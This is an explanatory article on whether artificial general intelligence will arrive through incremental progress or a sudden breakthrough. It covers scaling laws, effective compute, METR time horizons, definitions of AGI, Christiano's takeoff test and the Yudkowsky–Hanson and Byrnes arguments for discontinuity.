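# Incremental and sudden paths to artificial general intelligence, and what could slow the incremental one

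## What incremental and sudden paths to general intelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Today's systems do part of that work, and researchers disagree about how the rest will come. On an incremental path, developers reach AGI through many successive improvements to existing kinds of system. On a sudden path, one advance puts capability far above the earlier trend. A related dispute concerns the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans, or beyond large organisations of humans, in nearly every cognitive field.

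If progress is incremental, people live with somewhat weaker systems before the strongest ones appear, and they can correct mistakes on the way. A large jump could give one company or government a decisive lead over everyone else, or make the outcome depend on a single deployment. Both arguably require a large jump, according to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological history for clues about AI.

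### How developers build and measure current models

The leading models are neural networks with billions or more adjustable numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text from a website, book or computer program and predicts the next word or word fragment. Training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct answer more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar and a great deal about the world, because both improve its predictions.

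Reinforcement learning comes next, and it trains the model by trial and reward instead of by imitation. The model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to use the methods that succeeded. Developers can also let the finished model compute for longer on each answer, so that it can write out intermediate steps and drop one approach for another before it replies. This adds to the cost of each use but doesn't change the model itself.

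All of this can grow gradually, and forecasters measure the growth in several ways. For inputs, they use effective compute. In a 2023 study of takeoff speeds for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson describes it as combining computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold.

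Measuring the output is harder because good tests don't stay useful for long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, notes that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score, so that models from different years can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Another measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that the evaluator METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks.

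### Competing definitions of AGI

None of these measures has a mark on it where AGI begins. That depends on the definition, and several are in use.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Some expert surveys have used high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that could do the work of most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person. This bar is lower in one respect, since the AI only has to match a typical worker. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 27 percent on this standard and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. Long-term memory was one of the weak areas. A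 system could in principle outperform humans at most economically valuable work while scoring poorly in one of the ten domains, and so meet OpenAI's definition but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor", which many readers would take to mean much the same thing.

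Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; widely adopted products use it; and it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Most of the dispute about incremental and sudden paths concerns the first event, although an influential test by Paul Christiano uses the third.

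### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. That weekend, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, called the post Huang's most provocative statement of the AI boom.

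*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The term once had legal force because an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a trigger tied to AGI. That trigger was gone by September 2026, so OpenAI could declare AGI without losing anything. Huang also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. This was his second such announcement of the year, and his grounds had changed. The first rested on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

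The claims did have some evidence behind them. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that test with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Its score was therefore either well short of the maximum or nearly perfect, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. By contrast, AGI Society cites a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage under which success on at least eight of ten specified tasks would count as strong evidence of generality. The choice of tasks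 is debatable, but a claim based on that list could be shown to be false.

People who have worked on AGI for decades disagree about whether the same systems qualify. Musser collected several of their views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, which were poor at many things but could attempt almost anything. On this view, generality is separate from skill, so a system can be general but weak, like an early chatbot, or superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field, thinks that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do alone, though faster.

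It may be better, then, to think of AGI as a range of capabilities than as a single threshold. Brockman came close to this view in an interview that 卜 summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*. He suggested that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross the threshold most people have in mind. If OpenAI's president cannot say which of three models crosses it, there may be no single day when AGI arrives. This matters more if progress is incremental, because models would satisfy the various definitions one after another over a period of years, and people could argue throughout about whether AGI is here. A large enough jump would satisfy all the definitions at once, so the choice of definition would hardly affect the date.

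### Measuring a jump

The idea of a jump in progress is vague without a way to measure its size. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. For example, a computer chess record set in 2007 was above the trend by a little more than five years of earlier progress.

Suppose a capability score has risen by 5 points a year for a decade and then rises by 20 points in one year. That is four years of progress at the old rate. One of those years was expected anyway, so the score is now three years ahead of trend. To be ten years ahead, it would have to rise by 55 points in that year. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of roughly that size large, and such jumps are rare in the history of technology.

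The size of a discontinuity depends partly on what shape we assume the earlier trend had. Suppose a yearly score went from 10 to 20 to 40, and then reached 80. If the early trend is treated as a straight line, the average gain is 15 points a year, and the last step of 40 points is worth about 2.7 years of progress. If it is treated as yearly doubling, the last step is exactly on trend and there is no discontinuity. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment to choose between such readings. The choice matters for AI because much of its progress looks more like doubling than like a straight line.

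The other choice is what to measure. The first unit of any new product raises the number of such products from zero to one, which by this method counts as infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts excludes these cases and looks for jumps in measures that people already cared about and were already improving. The number of AGI systems will certainly jump from zero to one on some definition. The interesting question is whether a broader measure, such as the share of paid work that machines can do, jumps at the same time.

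### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call the arrival of AGI sudden may mean that progress breaks with its earlier trend, that progress is fast, or that AGI is coming soon. Knowing whether one of these claims is true does not settle the others.

A trend can be both smooth and very steep. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, yet the slope is too steep to ski down safely. Alexander was discussing Davidson's forecast, which has no leap in it. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A sudden break in the trend, on the other hand, could be far off if it depends on an idea that nobody will have for forty years.

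Incremental progress may even bring AGI sooner. When AI improves gradually, moderately capable systems exist for some time before AGI, and they attract money and help with research. If nothing useful exists until the final breakthrough, the search for it gets no such help. For this reason, the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to calling smooth progress "slow", as was common in the older debate.

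### Christiano's output test

That habit comes largely from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed an economic test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In the wording given by AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling happens before any four-year doubling is complete.

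"Slow" is relative here. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, while at 3 percent, close to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow takeoff" to mean one lasting decades or centuries, and Christiano's slow case could fit in Bostrom's middle category of months or years.

A reply, apparently by Christiano, to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, while AI output triples every year, going from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output rises from 101 to 200 over the first four years, then from 200 to 400 in the fifth. The four-year rise is just short of a doubling, but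 any ordinary growth in human output would complete it. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the world economy quadruples in five years.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, just as smoothly, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only 12.5, because total output then goes from 112.5 to 225. Over the preceding four years, AI has added only about 12 percent to the economy. No four-year doubling has occurred, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though the AI trend never broke. The test measures how much AI changes the economy before the most rapid growth begins, and it cannot by itself show whether there was a sudden breakthrough. If people and AI produce more together than separately, AI's economic effect appears earlier and takeoff looks slower.

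Christiano's estimates show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In a later reply, Christiano raised this to 40–50 percent, mostly for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He put the chance of a leap resembling "teleportation" below 10 percent and said it was falling.

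Holders of the four main views differ on all three questions:

| View | Does progress break with its trend? | How fast is progress near AGI? | How soon does AGI come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing systems improve step by step into AGI | No | Fast, at about the pace of recent years | Within years, if the trends hold |
| One breakthrough brings AGI | Yes, by many years of earlier progress | Extremely fast once someone finds the missing idea | Hard to date, since the idea could come next year or much later |
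| Gradual progress speeds up once AI does AI research | No single jump, but the trend steepens | Moderate at first, then extremely fast | Usually within years |
| The gradual path takes decades | No | Slow, with long delays between invention and wide use | Decades from now |

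## The case that existing systems will improve step by step into general intelligence

Gradualists expect AGI to arrive as one more model in a long series, somewhat better than the model before it. The economist Robin Hanson defended an early form of this view in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a sudden leap. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be human brains copied into computers. Scott Alexander observes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. Gradualists now mostly start from Paul Christiano's version of the argument.

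### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues from competition. If many groups want to build an extremely intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent one first, because it is easier. This weaker system will be almost as useful, so it will already have transformed the world by the time the better one appears. It will have brought economic growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the better system would. The same argument applies to the weaker system and its slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to the present.

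The argument depends on there being many competitors, because a lone inventor could work in private until the better version was ready. That assumption looks safer now than it did in 2018. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of test results, covers models from seven developers in the United States and China between March 2025 and May 2026. But all seven build large neural networks. If AGI needs a different approach that only one small group is pursuing, the number of developers working on neural networks doesn't support the argument.

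Christiano's argument also depends on a slightly worse version being easier to build. That is true of cars, since a slower engine takes less engineering than a faster one. But a formula that solves all quadratic equations is no harder to find than one that solves half of them, because the right method gives the general solution at once. Today's models seem more like cars, since a developer can train a smaller network of the same design for less money, and it will work a little less well.

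Finally, the slightly worse version has to be nearly as valuable. Partly capable AI is clearly worth something, unlike a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes one existing system that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. This supports the weaker claim that systems short of AGI are valuable. Christiano's stronger claim is that the last systems before AGI will transform the economy, and nobody can check that until economic growth rises well above its usual pace.

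Even if Christiano's argument holds, it only shows that a slightly worse system will come before the better one, and the gap could be five years or five days. To conclude that the path will take years, gradualists also need evidence about how fast AI improves and whether it improves smoothly.

### What ten times more computing power buys

The best evidence that models improve smoothly comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Researchers find one by training many models of different sizes and plotting their errors. When each axis goes up in multiples (1, 10, 100), the points fall close to a straight line, a relationship known as a power law.

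Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early example in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With model size and data well chosen for the budget, their result is roughly:

L = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, C is the training compute and k is a constant. Multiplying C by ten multiplies L by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11 percent. Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute.

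That formula would let the error fall all the way to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Later researchers have disputed the exact constants but kept the form of the equation.

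Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, for which the formula predicts an error of 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so ten times more compute allows about 3.2 times more of each. The predicted error then falls to 1.86, which means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next fragment rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. Under this formula, no model could exceed about 18.5 percent.

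Gradualists care more about the regularity of this improvement than its size, which looks small for ten times the money. The curve has no long plateau followed by a sudden jump, and a company can estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it.

Small gains in accuracy can also make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that fails on one step in 100 has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If it fails on one step in 200, it has an even chance of getting through 138, so halving the rate of mistakes doubles the length of task it can do. In real work, a mistake is less likely to ruin the task because models can notice it and go back, but the example helps explain how slow progress in accuracy can lead to fast progress in the length of tasks models can do.

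Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and cite cases where the simple formulas break down. The formulas above also apply only to pretraining and predict only the average error, so a developer can't use them to work out whether the next model will be able to write a legal brief.

### How fast effective compute is growing

If ten times more compute yields one modest improvement, the pace of progress depends on how quickly compute grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. Hardware improvements have increased computing power per dollar about 1.5-fold each year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold each year over the past decade. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these trends increase effective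 compute by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or 11.25, each year.

| Source of growth | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5 times | 8 times | 58 times |
| More spending | 2.5 times | 98 times | 9,500 times |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 243 times | 59,000 times |
| All three multiplied | 11.25 times | 180,000 times | 32 billion times |

Genewein and colleagues round the yearly growth factor down from 11.25 to 10, which gives a 10-billion-fold increase over a decade instead of a 32-billion-fold one. Changing the inputs makes a bigger difference. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which would raise the yearly factor to 22.5. They consider tenfold a conservative figure and stress that it could be well off in either direction.

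If developers put a constant share of this growth into their largest training runs, they take about one tenfold step along the scaling law every year without needing a breakthrough. According to the report, most of the gain from better algorithms has come from many small changes, although how much came from a few large ones is contested.

Spending is the source of growth most likely to slow, since no industry can multiply its investment by 2.5 every year indefinitely. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a given AI task at least fourfold each year, according to the report. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only the richest companies can now afford would become available to almost anyone, even if the best models stopped improving.

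This arithmetic doesn't show how much more capable the models will be, and Genewein and colleagues leave that open. If each new ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, tenfold yearly growth gives steady, unspectacular progress, but if ability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is explosive. They also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Researchers have to test what the models can do to see which of these is happening.

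### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely used test of this kind. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

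A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

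From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing a little more than threefold each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent ones can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week.

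The pace has surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of developers' computing bills and they could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

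The evidence that the trend is real is much better than the evidence that any particular horizon is accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and the published data are not enough to check whether it did.

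The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This difference in difficulty makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it can't explain the recent acceleration, because the leading models passed the 30-minute mark before 2026.

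The figures for the newest models are the least certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Cotra's 12-hour figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older test set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results become more sensitive to the method of analysis as models approach the top of the test. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR later warned that the older set gives unreliable results above 16 hours. The newer set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal.

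A larger problem for the gradualist case is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR also times people who have little background on the task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and an experienced employee might finish much sooner.

Models do much worse when the work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the novelist and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's results with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. According to Faisal, the real figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that the length of task models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly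 from June to October than the projections implied.

The research group Epoch AI had a similar experience when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index, so a model can top the index and still fall short of what an employer wants.

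These results are compatible with gradual progress, but they suggest it has further to go than the time-horizon chart implies. Models also show signs of improvement on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use. None of the designs was good enough, but METR's staff rated the effort by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". A gradualist would expect this kind of improvement, although METR has too few tasks of this sort to measure its rate.

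### General ability from many systems

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to the assumption above that one model will eventually do everything. In his alternative, called comprehensive AI services, many separate systems each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. When a customer needs something new, some of these services build another by collecting data, training a system for the task and testing it.

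Such a network is general if it can produce a competent service for any task that comes up, even if no single part of it is generally intelligent. It would grow gradually, because developers add services one at a time and automate the development process part by part.

AI has not developed quite as Drexler described. Pretraining on huge amounts of varied text produced single models that can translate, program and do mathematics, and these have displaced many specialised systems. But developers increasingly use the general models in groups, with one agent planning the work and others carrying it out or checking it. A group can reliably do things that its members can't do reliably alone. For example, if one agent solves a problem 20 percent of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one solution 89 percent of the time.

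Having several agents attempt the same problem helps only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. It works well for computer programs with good tests but badly for research plans, where choosing between ten proposals may be as hard as writing one. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. Groups of agents are therefore likely to widen the gap between AI performance on work that can be easily checked and on other work, at least at first.

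Genewein and colleagues list large groups of cooperating agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, but that route begins with systems that are already AGI. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to reaching AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suggest that general ability could first appear in a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGI. If so, tests of individual models could miss the arrival of AGI.

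### Whether smooth progress could still bring a sudden change

Critics of the gradualist case can accept every curve above and still expect the world to change abruptly, because in their view automating the last step of a job matters far more than automating the earlier ones.

If a job takes ten hours of human work and AI does its share almost instantly, then once AI can do half of the job, the worker needs five hours and gets twice as much done. At 90 percent, the worker needs one hour and gets ten times as much done, and at 99 percent, a hundred times as much. At 100 percent, the worker no longer limits output, which depends only on how many copies of the AI the company can run. Even if the automated share climbs steadily, the last percentage point could increase the company's output more than the other 99 together.

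Gradualists reply using the same numbers. Before the last step is automated, each worker is already a hundred times more productive, so the final change takes place in an economy that AI has already transformed, as Christiano predicts. AI is also unlikely to go from failing at the last step to doing it perfectly overnight. It might succeed one time in ten, then half the time, then nearly always, and the worker would check a shrinking share of the results. The last step in accounting may also be automated years before the last step in surgery, so that many small jumps in different jobs add up to a fairly smooth rise across the economy.

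That last reply works only if the remaining steps are completed at different times. If thousands of jobs depend on the same missing ability, one advance could complete the remaining steps in all of them at once. The results on messy work make this a serious possibility, because on quite different tasks, models seem to have similar trouble judging whether work is good when there is no answer to check it against.

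Gradualists can answer that such a widely needed ability would be extremely valuable, so many companies would be trying to build it. Genewein and colleagues similarly observe that tasks only humans can do would become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. Christiano's argument then implies that we should expect someone to sell a slightly worse version of the ability first. The improvement on METR's test-design task fits this expectation. The gradualists' reply fails if the ability, like the quadratic formula, has no useful partial version.

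## The case that general intelligence will arrive with one breakthrough

People who expect a sudden path think general intelligence is like the quadratic formula, in that work on it yields little of value until somebody has the right idea, and then nearly everything follows. On this view, the leading companies could refine their models for years without getting much closer to AGI, and another group could then reach it within months.

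Yudkowsky defended this view against Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid gain in capability.) Hanson's best counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968, Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever been so far ahead, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

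Yudkowsky replied that AGI belongs in the same class as the first animal brains and the first human brains. He argued that those did take over the world because each gain in ability quickly helped produce the next, which never happened with Engelbart's tools.

Yudkowsky took up the subject again with Christiano in September 2021. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarizes the exchange and describes his position as a "phase change", like water turning to steam. By then AI Impacts had published a list of the arguments for a jump, with a reply to each. Katja Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she started the list because much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She found none of the arguments very compelling but suspected she was missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed with her.

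### From ape brains to human brains

The oldest argument for a sudden jump to general intelligence starts from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are only a few hundred thousand generations apart, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy, though the human brain is larger. Yet of the two species, only humans have learned to farm or landed on the Moon. If modest changes to an ape's brain made that much difference, a modest change to an AI system might too.

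Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds an argument based on the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If our ancestors had already been clever enough for their needs, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, just as a household with enough light uses less electricity when it buys better bulbs. Instead, the brain grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

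The mathematics of natural selection supports the same conclusion. A mutation that gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage, s, has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 percent and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had given a much smaller advantage than the one before, human brain evolution would have slowed almost to a halt. Yudkowsky sees no sign of such a slowdown in the fossil record.

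This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because the returns were steady over five million years. The sudden change was in what humans did with their brains, mostly in the last ten thousand years.

Christiano replies, in a passage *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that did well at being chimpanzees. It never favoured the ability to build technology, and it cannot select for benefits that arrive many generations later. AI developers, however, select for usefulness from the start, so they should get something useful out of the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee. AI Impacts likewise concludes that someone breeding animals for human-like success could probably have produced ones with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

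*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also asks whether a simple change would have let chimpanzees accumulate culture. If so, evolution missed an easy and enormous improvement for millions of years, and the question for AI is whether thousands of well-paid researchers could be missing a similar one.

The other problem for the argument is that much of the human advantage may come from language and the knowledge people pass on. A person who grew up alone would not invent agriculture, let alone rockets. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans leapt ahead because they overcame a weakness peculiar to evolution, which is that nearly everything an animal learned died with it. AI training doesn't have this weakness, because developers put most of their compute into one large model that learns from humanity's accumulated writing, so AI may already have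 had its equivalent of the human jump.

Yudkowsky foresaw this objection and doubts that humans have got most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. Speech is slow, and people can't copy skills directly from one brain to another, though AIs might be able to. He also gives the best counterargument to his own point, that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing.

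In 2021, Yudkowsky put less weight on what evolution had selected for. He argued that humans, however they came about, prove that a fairly small change in design can open up hundreds of new fields at once. That seems right, but AI would jump many years ahead of its trend only if similar but weaker designs were also nearly worthless, even to people trying hard to make money from them. We can't tell from chimpanzees whether this is true, because nobody has ever tried to breed them to be useful.

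### A system with one part missing

A machine can have almost every part it needs and still not work. Yudkowsky pointed out to Christiano that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly under power at all, rather than flying 80 percent slower. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a similar possibility for AI, in which a single insight turns "brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence".

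Suppose a research project needs five abilities, and its chance of success is the product of the five. If four are at 90 percent and the fifth is at 1 percent, the project succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Raising the fifth to 90 percent increases the success rate to 59 percent, a ninetyfold gain. But if developers can raise that ability by only ten points a year, the success rate climbs over about nine years, without a jump. Progress is sudden only if the last ability improves almost all at once, when the others are already good and nobody has found a way to work around the weak one.

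An AI that lacks some ability can usually still do part of a job while a person does the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation. Cars did not suddenly become better at finding their way when they began to drive themselves, because human drivers were already using computers to navigate. AI Impacts concedes that this works badly for speed, since a computer's millisecond reactions don't help when a human is driving. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its supervisor gains little from that speed until it can work without supervision.

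Investment should also smooth out the jump. AI Impacts gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times more to make. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. This reply is convincing when everyone knows where the threshold is, but much less so for an AI component that nobody has identified, because nobody knows what to spend the money on.

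### A simple core that runs on one graphics card

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like it, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks the whole cortex uses more or less one general learning method. The genome that specifies the brain is small, so the method can't be very complicated. Humans learned to farm, do science and run companies with this same design, unmodified.

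Byrnes makes unusually definite predictions about what would follow from finding this method:

| | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level AI | About one gaming graphics card |
| Training compute | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Research needed to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time this takes | 0 to 2 years |
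| Time until AGI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |

None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look useless until late in its development because it would not begin by imitating people. A language model becomes useful early by absorbing what humans have written. Byrnes thinks a better comparison is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess or Go and learned by playing against itself. Most of the work in developing such a system goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that takes very little more.

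Byrnes argues that such a valuable method could exist without anyone having found it yet. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that people could have had years earlier. He adds that a simple idea can be hard to find. Many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and confusion about how to infer causes from data lasted for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

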